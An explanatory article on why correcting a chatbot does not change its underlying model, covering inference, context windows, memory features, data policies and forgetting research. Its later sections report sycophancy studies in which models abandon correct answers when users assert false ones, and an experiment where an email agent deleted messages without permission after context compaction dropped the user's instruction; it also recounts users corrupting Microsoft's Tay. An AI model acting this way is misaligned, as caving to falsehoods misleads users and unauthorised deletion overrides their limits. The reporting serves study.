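# The belief that correcting a chatbot teaches the underlying model

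## The belief, and the parts of a chatbot it confuses

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which are very large statistical models of text. A company builds such a model from a huge collection of writing and then runs it for its users. When someone corrects a chatbot's mistake, it usually replies with an apology and the corrected answer, so it is natural to believe that correcting a chatbot in conversation changes the underlying model, at once or soon after.

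Correcting a widely used chatbot does not teach its underlying model, but it does change the rest of the conversation. The correction may also be saved in a note attached to the user's account, and the company may use its record of the chat to train a later model.

### Three forms of the belief

The belief takes three forms, which differ in who is expected to benefit from a correction and how soon. In the broadest form, the model learns at once for everyone, so a stranger who asks the same question an hour later gets the corrected answer. A narrower form limits the effect to the person who made the correction, whose own chatbot supposedly improves a little with every exchange. Other people expect no immediate change but assume that their correction will be in the next version. The distinction matters because evidence against one form can be irrelevant to another.

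An undated Substack essay, *How One Conversation Changed ChatGPT for Everyone*, is a clear example of the broadest form of the belief. Its writer had asked ChatGPT about a medical topic and objected that the answers were too absolute. ChatGPT's wording then became more cautious, replacing flat statements that something has no effect with statements about what current evidence suggests. The writer concluded that ChatGPT had changed how it answers in general, and that "a single conversation can ripple outward, improving the answers future users receive."

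The essay is good evidence of what some people believe, but it provides no evidence about the model. There is no reason to doubt that the wording changed within that chat, since chatbots ordinarily do this. But the writer doesn't describe asking the question again from a different account, so the essay doesn't support the claim that the correction affected other users. A single test would have settled little. According to OpenAI's public help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the same question can get different answers because the model's responses involve some randomness. To detect an effect on other users, someone would have to ask the question many times before and after the correction, from accounts unconnected to the original chat.

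The personal form of the belief can lead people to waste considerable effort. In a blog post, *Training is not the same as chatting*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) described people who had spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT sessions in the hope of "training" a better bot, which he called a waste of time. He also described people who refused to try chatbots at all because they did not want to contribute to the training data. He thought this worry was by no means irrational but was often based on a similar misunderstanding of how the tools work. Finding out how common the belief is requires surveys rather than anecdotes like these.

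### What the model is, and what happens when it answers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the town library is open, and it answers that the library opens on Sundays. The user, who lives round the corner from the library, replies, "The library is closed on Sundays."

The model that produced the wrong answer is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with code that interprets them. The weights determine the model's output for a given input. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for Claude, so the user's reply about the library is nine or ten tokens long.

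Training is the process that changes the weights. OpenAI's help page illustrates it with an unfinished sentence for the model to complete, "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's guesses are largely random. Training adjusts the weights slightly to reflect the patterns in the text, and after millions of sentences the model gives high probability to continuations such as "right" or "around". A further stage of training, called fine-tuning, adjusts the same weights using additional data, such as examples of good answers or people's rankings of rival answers. It turns a model that only continues text into one that behaves like an assistant. The developer does all this before releasing the model, using data it has collected.

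Inference is the running of the trained model to produce an answer. Write *x* for the tokens that the model receives and *W* for its weights. At each step the model computes

P(next token | *x*, *W*),

that is, a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, usually with some chance involved, adds it to the end of *x*, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Training changes *W*. Inference reads *W* and leaves it as it was, since no training step runs while the model answers. The user's sentence about the library becomes part of *x*, and this is the main thing to hold on to: a correction is a change of input.

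Programmers call a model like this stateless because its weights keep nothing from one call to the next. Any continuity has to come from the input. A chatbot can hold a conversation only because the product sends the whole exchange to the model again with every new message, as Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial for users, explains. When the user asks a second question about the library, the input contains the original question, the wrong answer, the correction, the chatbot's reply to it and the new question, in that order. This text grows with each message, and a new chat starts a new text.

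The text cannot grow for ever, because the context window limits how much of it a model can take into account when it writes an answer. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the window in the company's larger current models holds up to a million tokens, a length the tutorial compares to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Few people will chat long enough to push a correction about library hours out of a window that size, although uploaded documents and search results also take up room.

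The "next version" form of the belief also involves the term "model version", which means one fixed set of weights that a provider releases and later replaces. In *Model IDs and versioning*, a page for software developers, Anthropic commits not to update the weights behind an existing model identifier and says it releases updated models under new identifiers. Users of a chat app may not notice a new version, because the provider can change the model without renaming the app.

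### The product around the model

The name "ChatGPT" refers to more than a set of weights, which causes some of the confusion. In *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), the psychologist Zhicheng Lin distinguishes the model from the system that a company builds around it. The system adds standing instructions that precede the user's first message, an interface, safety filters, tools such as web search, and stores of data. "ChatGPT remembered what I told it" can therefore be true of the product even though the model's weights have not changed.

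The product can also change while the model's weights stay the same. Anthropic tells developers that updates to the systems around the model, such as the safety classifiers or the software that selects each token, occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. So if a user corrects a chatbot on Monday and gets a better answer on Friday, the correction may not be the reason. The company may have switched to a new model version or adjusted the surrounding systems, Friday's chat may have included a web search that Monday's did not, or the chatbot may have produced the right answer by chance.

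### Three kinds of memory

Lin sorts what people loosely call a chatbot's memory by where the information sits.

Parametric memory is information stored in the model's weights. Lin describes it as a lossy, biased compression of the training data. It lets a model name the capital of France without help, but it is likely to be poor on the opening hours of one small library.

Contextual memory is the text currently in the context window, which consists of the conversation so far and anything the product has fetched and put there. A user's correction starts as part of this text and can affect an answer only while it remains in the window.

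External memory is information the product stores outside the model, such as logs, user profiles and collections of documents. It affects an answer only after software copies it into the context window. In an example from Anthropic's tutorial, a user states a preference on Tuesday, Claude writes it down, and the product inserts the note before the user's first message on Thursday. The chatbot seems to the user to have learned something, though its weights may be the same as they were on Tuesday.

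Lin's third category is rather wide for the question of what a correction teaches. It includes both notes that the product shows the model a day or two later and logs that may never reach a model again. His diagram of a chatbot does mark logs as possible material for future training. This matters because a saved note returns to the context window for one account, while a log may become training data and so affect the weights of a later version and, in principle, everyone who uses it.

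Lin uses these distinctions to correct two opposite mistakes. The first is to treat the chatbot as an ever-growing diary that learns from every conversation. Companies do store a great deal of what users type, but not in the model. The second is to believe that the system remembers nothing, that it produces each reply in isolation, and that any continuity is a trick of the interface. "It remembers nothing" is a fair description of the weights during use, but it leaves out the context window and everything the product saves. In Lin's account, the first mistake leads people to trust apparent learning too much, while the second leads developers to build systems as if no information carried over. He wants users to ask where a product stores information, how long it keeps it and how it uses it again, instead of asking whether the model remembers them.

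Willison wrote in 2024 that every new chat starts with a clean slate, and he described ChatGPT's memory feature, then recent, as a workaround that recorded short notes. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, in its autumn 2026 edition, lists past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources ChatGPT can now use. Willison's account of the model is still correct, but a user who opens a new chat is often no longer "starting again from scratch".

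Storage differs from learning, and Lin argues that even careful institutions confuse the two. He objects to guidance from the American Psychological Association, which warns authors that the organisation running a generative AI system will likely have access to what they enter. He says the warning lumps together products with quite different rules on data. This seems a little harsh, since the warning is about who can see the material, and it is accurate for many consumer products. But a reader can easily go from "the company has my sentence" to "the model has learned my sentence". ChatGPT's settings keep the two separate. Turning off model training does not delete a user's chats, according to OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ*.

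### Where the library correction can go

The user has told the chatbot that the library is closed on Sundays, and the chatbot has agreed. What happens to that correction depends on the user's settings, whether the user presses a rating button, and what the company later decides to do with its records.

| Where the sentence can go | Whose answers it can change | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the model version in use | Nobody's | No change |
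| Context window of the current conversation | This user's, in this chat | While the sentence stays in the window |
| Saved memory | This account's, in later chats | Until the user deletes the note or the product revises it |
| Feedback system, if the user presses thumbs-down | Nobody's at first; possibly those of a later version's users | While that later version is in service |
| Conversation log, if the provider trains on it | Possibly those of everyone who uses a later version | While that later version is in service |
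| Weights of an unusual system that trains while people use it | Those of everyone who shares the weights | Until further training alters them |

Most of these rows say "can" because the effect is not guaranteed. OpenAI says that saved memory does not retain every detail of every conversation, and a fact about a building may be less likely to be saved than a fact about the user. If a user gives a response a thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* gives a storage period of up to five years for a rated conversation. Without a rating, OpenAI may still train on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but by default it does not train on chats from its business products.

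As the first row shows, the models behind mainstream chatbots do not learn from a correction at once for everyone. People who think the chatbot learns for them alone may well see the behaviour they expect if memory is on and the product has saved a note, but that behaviour comes from the note, which has no effect on other accounts. The expectation that a correction will be in the next version is the hardest to dismiss, because OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT improves through further training on their conversations. But that statement is about many conversations and later training, and a company's permission to use a chat does not guarantee that the next model will give the right closing time for one library.

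## Why the weights do not change while people use the model

When a user corrects a chatbot and it agrees that the library is closed on Sundays, its weights stay exactly the same. This is because generating a reply (inference) and adjusting the weights (training) are separate calculations. Companies could run both at once, and a few systems do change their weights during use, but there are good practical reasons to keep the two separate.

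### Inference and training, step by step

During inference, the software turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers and passes these lists through the model's layers. Each layer multiplies the lists by some of the weights and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The last layer produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into the probabilities P(next token | *x*, *W*), where *x* is again the text so far and *W* is the weights. A correction changes *x* and therefore the probabilities, an effect researchers call in-context learning, but no step in inference changes *W*.

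Training begins with the same calculation and then goes further. Suppose a developer wants the model to learn the sentence "On Sundays the library is closed." The training software feeds in "On Sundays the library is" and treats "closed" as the target, meaning the token that the model should have predicted. Say the model gives that token a probability of 0.2. The software now needs a number for how bad this prediction was, which is called the loss and written L. The standard choice for language models, as Zhicheng Lin notes, is next-token cross-entropy. For a single token it is

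L = −log P(target | *x*, *W*)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.2 gives a loss of about 1.61 and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11. A perfect prediction would give zero.

Next the software works backwards through the layers, from the output to the input, and calculates how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight were slightly larger. This is the backward pass. Its result is the gradient, ∇L, a list with one entry for every weight. Then comes the step that changes the model:

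W ← W − η∇L

The arrow means that the value on the right replaces the old value of W. The Greek letter η (eta) is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. If a weight is 0.500, its entry in the gradient is 2 and η is 0.01, the new weight is 0.480. The minus sign is needed because the gradient points towards a higher loss, and training has to lower it. Developers average the loss over many examples and use more elaborate versions of this rule, but every version changes the weights.

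Any text in a chat could in principle provide the targets this procedure needs, but a person or program has to choose them, for example by deciding whether the model should learn to predict the user's sentence or its own second answer. The user may also be wrong about the library, or joking. Even systems designed to learn from their users face this problem. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small model that learns from people's reactions while it works. A separate judge decides what the model should learn from, because the reactions have to be interpreted first.

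An ordinary chat product does not update the model's weights while the user is typing. Its software calculates no loss and runs no backward pass. A backward pass would take considerably more memory than producing an answer, because it needs intermediate results from all the layers. Even if the software did compute a gradient, the model would not change until a program wrote new values into the weights, and into every copy of them that the company was running. If the chatbot replies "Thanks, I'll remember that", it has produced that sentence by inference like any other, so the reply is not evidence of an update.

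### How a stateless model holds a conversation

A chat app resends the whole exchange with every message. Developers who call Claude from their own programs have to do this themselves by default. In an example from Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a request containing only "Hello, Claude" comes to 12 input tokens. The next request repeats the greeting and the reply, adds a question, and comes to 30.

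The guide also says that developers can write Claude's earlier replies in a transcript themselves. A program could therefore send the model an invented conversation in which it had already accepted the correction about the library, and the model would continue from there. The program could also delete a real correction from the transcript. The model would then answer as though the user had never made it, which could not happen if the correction had gone into the weights.

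In a consumer app, the company's software sends the transcript of the chat with each new message, and a great many people share the same weights. In 2024, Willison quoted Jason Clinton, an Anthropic engineer, who described a single model file that never changes and is loaded onto tens of thousands of identical servers. The number of servers has probably changed since. Two messages in one chat can therefore go to different machines, and the conversation still makes sense because the transcript goes with it. If the first machine had somehow altered its own copy of the weights, a reply from a second machine would not reflect the change.

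Some developer services now store the conversation so that the program doesn't have to resend the transcript. This changes who holds the transcript but leaves the model's weights unchanged. OpenAI tells developers that each request for text is "independent and stateless", but it also offers to store the conversation so that a program can continue it by sending an identifier. OpenAI calls this service stateful, though the model still has to process the earlier messages and OpenAI still bills them as input tokens. Google has a similar service for Gemini, in which the server uses an identifier to look up the history. Only the inputs and outputs carry over, so the developer has to send the standing instructions again with each request.

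Caches are a subtler case because they hold something the model has computed. While a model processes a token, it calculates intermediate values, called keys and values, that it uses again when processing later tokens. Recalculating them at every turn of a long conversation would be slow and expensive, so providers keep them for a while. The cache contains the results of applying W to one particular text, and if it expires, the software recalculates them from the transcript.

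A cache could not carry the library correction into a stranger's chat. In OpenAI's system, a request can reuse cached values only if it begins with exactly the same content as the request that created them. A chat that matched a cached passage containing the correction would therefore already contain the correction.

| What the provider stores | What it holds | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic message thread (a test feature) | The conversation | Expires 5 minutes after the last request; deleted within an hour of the last use |
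| OpenAI response | One response, for use in later turns | 30 days by default; no such limit if it belongs to a stored conversation |
| Google interaction | One turn, with its inputs and outputs | 55 days for paying developers, 1 day for others |
| Anthropic's *Prompt caching* | Intermediate values | 5 minutes or 1 hour, renewed by use |
| OpenAI prompt cache, recent models | Intermediate values | At least 30 minutes or 12 hours, as the developer chooses |

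These periods apply to developer services, and the consumer apps have their own rules on keeping chats.

### A check on an open-weight model

Readers can check whether a conversation changes the weights of an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The smaller models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, for example, run on an ordinary laptop. The check compares the weight file's checksum, a short code computed from every byte of the file, before and after the conversation. If even one weight in the file changed, the two checksums would almost certainly differ.

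1. Download the weight file and compute its checksum, with the command `sha256sum` on Linux, `shasum -a 256` on a Mac or `Get-FileHash` in Windows PowerShell. If the weights come in several files, do this for each.
2. Load the model into a local chat program, ask about something it gets wrong, and correct it until it gives the right answer.
3. Close the program and compute the checksum again.
4. Open the program, start a new chat with any memory feature switched off, and ask the original question several times.

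With an ordinary chat program, the two checksums match. The fourth step is there because a program could in theory alter the copy of the weights in the computer's working memory without saving it to the file, which would leave the checksum unchanged. Closing the program discards that copy, so any changes to it cannot affect the new chat. The old chat may still be on the disk, but in a separate file.

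Fine-tuning the same model for even a few steps and saving the result over the original file should change the checksum, which would show that the test can detect learning.

Users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can't run this test because they have no access to the weight files. For those products, the evidence is the companies' statements and the fact that a conversation works without any change to the weights. Anthropic has committed to keeping both the weights and the configuration behind a model identifier unchanged. It says developers commonly make a related mistake, assuming that a model name without a date always points to the newest version.

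### Why companies keep the weights fixed

For a model to learn from each user separately, each user would need their own copy of the weights. Willison described a model as an enormous file of "many GB". If the file were 100 gigabytes and the product had ten million users, their private copies would take up a billion gigabytes of storage. Memory would be a harder problem than storage, because the weights have to be in the memory of expensive processors for the model to answer quickly. A private copy would occupy that memory even between its owner's messages, when a shared copy could be serving other people.

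A cheaper design is for everyone to share the main model and for each user to have a small set of extra weights. LoRA is the best-known technique for training such weights. Cost is a strong reason not to give everyone a full private copy, but it doesn't rule out personal weights. The technical difficulty is in training the extra weights on one correction after another.

Neural networks that learn things in sequence tend to lose what they learned earlier. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s. It happens because the same weights contribute to many different answers. When the loss measures only the sentence about the library, the gradient is calculated to improve that sentence, without accounting for how the update changes the model's answers about French grammar or the boiling point of water.

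Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, measured how much a model forgets when it learns in roughly the way believers in instant learning imagine. They taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, updating the weights immediately on a batch of paraphrases of each fact. Then they tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions. The model's score fell by 89% when the updates could change all the weights, and by 71% with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead.

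A third method did much better. It replaced one layer of the model with a pool of a million memory slots, and for each new fact it updated only the 500 slots that the fact used heavily and general text used rarely. The score on NaturalQuestions fell by only 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well.

The 89% figure does not predict what would happen in a commercial chatbot, because the model was tiny by current standards and the training text was about as narrow as it could be. But learning from corrections would be just as narrow, and Lin and colleagues give the example of learning a preference from a single message. In a second experiment, they used documents rewritten in varied ways, and the two ordinary methods learned much better but still forgot more than the method with memory slots.

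Newly learned facts can also displace earlier ones. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), Qwen3 models learned twenty facts in sequence, each written into weights that the earlier ones had already changed. Accuracy on the earlier facts improved substantially when the training examples for the later facts were more varied, but changing the earlier fact's own examples had no clear effect. Forgetting was not always complete, since a model could fail to use a fact while some trace of it remained in its output probabilities. If a chatbot learned in this way, whether the library correction survived would depend a good deal on what the model was taught afterwards, which the user who made the correction does not control.

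Changing a model's weights one correction at a time can also damage the model. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) examines weight editing, which directly alters selected weights to change particular facts. Two well-known methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, failed after about 2,000 edits made one after another. The edits stopped working, and the models' general language ability fell sharply. Editing still worked when 10,000 edits were made together as a batch. This is a reason to collect corrections and apply them together later, if they are to go into the weights at all.

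Forgetting doesn't prevent companies from updating models. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports that when models continue training on newer web material at large scale, the loss of general abilities is not the main way the process fails. According to the paper, earlier results were more pessimistic because they largely assumed unrelated streams of data, whereas successive collections of web pages overlap a great deal. A correction typed into a chat is much closer to the case of unrelated data. The research on forgetting therefore supports keeping the weights fixed between large updates, but gives much less reason to keep them fixed permanently.

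Hostile users are another reason. The usual example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and promoted as getting smarter the more people talked to it. Within a day Tay was posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. It is unclear how much Tay learned from users, although people often say that Twitter users taught it to be racist. Some of the offensive posts only repeated what users had told Tay to say, which requires no learning. Two days after the launch, Microsoft vice-president Peter Lee wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability. He did not say what the vulnerability was, or whether the conversations had changed Tay's weights, some store of phrases, or only its immediate replies.

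Tay is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a model trains on its users' messages, but better evidence that people will organise to corrupt a public chatbot within hours of its release. If every correction changed the shared weights, false corrections would change them too, and a group could submit the same falsehood thousands of times. Training after the conversation, rather than during it, gives a company a chance to filter out such attempts.

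Finally, companies test a model before they release it, and the results apply to the weights they tested. Anthropic publishes a summary for each named model, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September 2026, and a longer report called a system card. If conversations kept changing the weights, these documents would soon describe a model no longer in use. Zhicheng Lin points out that fine-tuning alters the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, and that it can shift the model's style and the requests it refuses. A series of small updates about opening hours could therefore, in principle, weaken a refusal that the company had tested.

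Fixed weights also make faults easier to trace. When a developer notices an unexpected change in a model's behavior but its identifier has stayed the same, Anthropic says the most likely cause is an update to the surrounding infrastructure. If the weights changed with use, developers would have to consider them as a possible cause every time.

Zhicheng Lin argues that evaluators should test the whole product, including its instructions, tools and memory, instead of the model's fixed weights alone.

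## What a correction changes inside one conversation

Within one conversation, the correction about the library can affect the chatbot's answers for hundreds of messages or fade after a few.

### The library correction, step by step

The table shows the text the model receives each time it writes a reply. It leaves out the product's standing instructions and the markers that separate messages. The token counts use Anthropic's estimate of 3.5 characters per token.

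| Reply the model has to write | Text in the input | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| To the first question | When is the town library open? | 9 |
| To the correction | When is the town library open? It is open every day, including Sundays. The library is closed on Sundays. | 29 |
| To a second question | When is the town library open? It is open every day, including Sundays. The library is closed on Sundays. You're right. It is closed on Sundays. Can I borrow a book there this Sunday? | 51 |
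| To the first question, in a new chat | When is the town library open? | 9 |

When the model replies to the correction, its input contains two incompatible statements about Sundays. "Closed" is now a much more probable continuation than before, presumably because in ordinary writing, text that follows a correction usually agrees with it.

The model can do more than repeat the correction. The second question doesn't ask about opening hours, but the model can infer from the correction that the user won't be able to borrow a book on Sunday.

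In a new chat with no saved note about the library, the model receives the same input as it did before the correction, so it can repeat the original error.

Starting a new chat does not by itself remove an error. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, took 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, had answered wrongly twice, and asked each again in a new chat. The model got none right. Nobody had corrected it beforehand, so the experiment did not test whether a correction carries over.

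*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) comes closer to such a test. Its researchers objected to harmful answers from several chatbots, and every chatbot acknowledged the harm within the same session. When the researchers resent the original prompts in fresh sessions, on the same day and a week later, the four models that rarely refused still answered at least 99% of them. But the researchers inferred some related figures from the fact that the models are stateless, so the paper only modestly supports what the design already implies.

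### Whether in-context learning is learning

In-context learning became widely known in 2020, when Brown and colleagues showed that OpenAI's GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its input. Someone who believes that corrections teach the model could reasonably object that this is learning, since the user supplied a fact and the model's answers improved, even on a new question. Some theoretical work seems to support this objection by showing that text in the context window can have the same effect as a change to the weights.

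*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind. In one layer of a model, the first part, called attention, gathers information from the other tokens and produces a list of numbers. The second part starts by multiplying that list by a matrix of weights, *U*, a small portion of all the model's weights *W*. Attention produces a list *a* when the correction is not in the input and a list *b* when it is, so with the correction the layer computes *Ub*.

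The question is whether a changed matrix could give the same result without the correction. It would have to satisfy

(*U* + Δ*U*)*a* = *Ub*

A solution exists whenever *a* is not all zeros, and the smallest one is

Δ*U* = *U*(*b* − *a*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

Here *a*ᵀ is the list *a* written as a row, and ‖*a*‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Suppose each symbol stands for a single number, with *U* = 0.5, *a* = 2 and *b* = 3. With the correction, the layer computes 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The formula gives Δ*U* = 0.5 × 1 × 2 / 4 = 0.25, so the changed weight is 0.75, which gives 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 as well.

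The simple version of the theorem covers one layer without the shortcut connections that real models have, and the paper extends it to stacks of layers with them. In a check on a ten-layer model trained on simple regression problems, the two calculations agreed to within about a millionth. The equivalence is mathematically solid and does not depend on a special kind of attention.

But the computer never calculates Δ*U*. It calculates *Ub* with the original weights, and the changed matrix describes a different calculation that would have given the same result. Δ*U* also differs from one token to the next, because *a* and *b* do. The correction is equivalent to different weight changes when the model answers "When is the town library open?" and when the user asks about borrowing a book. In general, no single fixed change exactly reproduces the effect of the context. Once the correction is no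 longer in the input, *b* equals *a* and Δ*U* is zero.

The theorem also holds for any text and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained model. True and false statements about the library both have equivalent weight changes. The equivalence alone therefore can't show that a model has learned in the sense of getting better at a task.

A stronger claim is that in-context learning works like gradient descent, the training procedure that adjusts weights to reduce a loss. Von Oswald and colleagues argued for this in 2023, using simplified models on linear regression, which means fitting a straight-line relationship to examples. Dherin and colleagues derive a similar result. With linear attention, which standard chatbots don't use, and suitably chosen weights, processing the examples is exactly equivalent to one step of gradient descent. This proves that a model of this type can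 carry out such a step, but not that a commercial chatbot does so when a user mentions opening hours.

For ordinary attention, the evidence is experimental. Dherin and colleagues compared the equivalent weight changes with fine-tuning on the same regression examples and found that both reduced the error in similar ways. They also point out that almost any sequence of weight changes can be written as gradient descent, so the form alone shows little.

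Whether this counts as learning depends on whether learning requires a lasting change in the learner. People would disagree, for example, about whether someone who remembers a phone number just long enough to dial it has learned it. But the belief about chatbots requires the underlying model to be different afterwards, and the mathematics does not support that. Dherin and colleagues did approximate the effect of one context with a fixed change to the weights of a one-layer model, but they had to calculate the change from many sample queries and then apply it, which an ordinary chat product does not do.

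### When the user is wrong

If the user had mistakenly told the chatbot that the library was closed on Tuesdays, it might have apologised and changed its answer just the same. A changed answer therefore doesn't show that the model recognised an error. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency to agree with users rather than answer accurately, and they have traced it partly to training on human judgements that favour agreeable answers.

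An experimenter has to offer false corrections as well as true ones to separate the two possibilities. Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions, of which it got 119 right and 81 wrong. When the user followed up with the correct answer, the model corrected 57 of its 81 wrong answers (70%). When the user instead stated a plausible wrong answer, the model abandoned 77 of its 119 right answers (65%). The model was nearly as easy to mislead as to correct.

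The answer named in the message mattered more than the objection. When the user said only "I think that's wrong", the model corrected 12 wrong answers and made 71 right ones wrong. Wording also had some effect. When the message combined the false answer with an explicit objection, the model changed 30 right answers rather than 77.

Other models were better at distinguishing true corrections from false ones. Microsoft's Phi-4 corrected 50 wrong answers when the user objected and gave the right answer, and it abandoned only 8 right answers when the user objected and gave a false one. Its weights evidently contained some information that helped it reject false answers to trivia questions. They would probably contain much less about the opening hours of one small library, so a model may have to rely mostly on the user for facts like that.

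Some larger commercial models rarely change their answers when challenged, but that doesn't make them good at accepting corrections. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) gave five models 5,111 maths problems, about half of them unsolvable. They then questioned every answer in three ways: asking "Are you sure?", asking whether the specific answer was correct, and suggesting that the answer should be 36, a number they chose because it was not the answer to any solvable problem.

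On the solvable problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o kept more than 99% of its right answers under all three challenges, but it also kept over 70% of its wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept about 98% of its right answers and corrected between 12% and 24% of its wrong ones, depending on the challenge. Claude's figures for wrong answers are based on only about 50 problems. The user expressed doubt or made a false suggestion but never supplied the right answer, so the test doesn't show how the models would react to a sound correction.

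The effect of a correction also depends on how much room the model has to reason. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked small open models multiple-choice questions and followed each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B could use at most 96 tokens in its reply, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43%, but it also abandoned more of its right answers (14%, up from 8%).

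Whether such a challenge helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If *a* is now the share of first answers that were right, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and *k* the share of right answers that it abandons, accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this is 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, a gain of 5.7 percentage points. With the same *c* and *k*, a model that initially got more than about 76% of the questions right would have become less accurate, because it would have had more right answers to lose.

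| Model and study | What the user wrote | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Tran) | An answer, true or false | 70% | 65% |
| Phi-4 (Tran) | An objection and an answer, true or false | About 83% | About 6% |
| GPT-4o (Lachenmaier and colleagues) | Doubt, or a false answer | About 5–10% | Under 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Lachenmaier and colleagues) | Doubt, or a false answer | 12–24% | About 2% |
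| Qwen3-4B, long replies (Lee) | Doubt | 43% | 14% |
| OLMo-2 7B, long replies (Lee) | Doubt | 34% | 20% |

The rows come from different questions, so they should not be read as a ranking, but they show a wide range of behaviour. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports that models in the earlier FlipFlop experiment reversed their answers about 46% of the time when asked "are you sure?", though models have changed since then.

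An apology is even weaker evidence of learning than a changed answer. In Lee's test, OLMo-2 7B, an open model, began about 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", but it abandoned only a fifth of its right answers. It often conceded and then repeated the same answer.

### How a long chat loses a correction

If the chatbot accepts the true correction about Sundays and the user moves on to other topics, the correction could stay in a window of 128,000 tokens for roughly 325 exchanges, or in a window of a million tokens for roughly 2,540. This estimate is based on the long test texts that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made for *Lost in Context Compaction* by joining real ChatGPT conversations. The texts averaged 101,121 tokens and 257 user messages, or about 393 tokens for each message and its reply.

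Documents use up the space much faster. At Willison's figure of three-quarters of a word per token, a 75,000-word manuscript takes 100,000 tokens, which would leave room for about 70 exchanges in the smaller window. The ChatGPT conversations date from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and longer replies would reduce all these numbers.

When the text no longer fits, the simplest remedy is truncation, in which the software drops the oldest messages. In the library chat, it would drop the original question and the wrong answer first, then the correction, and then the model's reply that the library is closed on Sundays. That reply could briefly keep the correct information in the input after the correction was gone. Once the reply was dropped too, the answer to a question about Sunday would depend on the weights again, and the old error could return in the same chat.

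Many products summarise older messages instead, a process called compaction. The summary is much shorter, but the correction survives only if the summary includes it. Wang and colleagues tested this with standing instructions from users, such as a request not to delete emails without confirmation. On average, the methods they tested kept only 17% of the instructions. Even with one model, GPT-5.4-mini, the share kept ranged from as many as 98% in one setting to fewer than 7% in another.

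In one experiment, a user asked an AI agent with access to an inbox to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, which condensed the conversation into a summary. Afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent deleted emails without permission in 13 sessions.

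Summaries may preserve facts better than instructions. In *LANTERN* (2026), which proposes a different way of storing old messages, ordinary summaries preserved about 63% of 1,894 facts from 94 conversations. The two tests used different material and different length limits, so the gap between 17% and 63% is hard to interpret. The library correction is a fact, but it would be a minor one in a long chat about something else, so a summary written to help the model continue its current task could easily omit it.

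A correction can also lose its influence while it is still in the context window. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, compared 15 models on tasks that a simulated user either stated in full or revealed over several messages. Performance averaged 39% lower when the task was revealed gradually, and models that went wrong tended not to recover. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to models misjudging what the user wants rather than to a lack of ability.

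A newer experiment is closer to a correction. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 414 tasks in programming, databases, mathematics and software tool use. A simulated user gave the details of each task over several messages. In one version, the user proposed changing a detail partway through and then confirmed the change. For example, a purchase of four bags became two, so the correct total fell from $300 to $150.

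The models solved 55.4% of the tasks when nothing changed and 49.9% when the user changed a detail. For tasks that a model solved without the change but failed with it, Chen and colleagues found traces of the old detail in 31% of the failed answers, and in 48% of those in mathematics. Further messages that only clarified the task lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points on average.

These figures probably overstate the risk to a simple correction about opening hours, because the tasks required the model to combine several details and the user was changing a request rather than correcting a mistake. The effect also varied by model. When the user changed a detail in the mathematics tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell from 77% to 64%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 65% to 69%.

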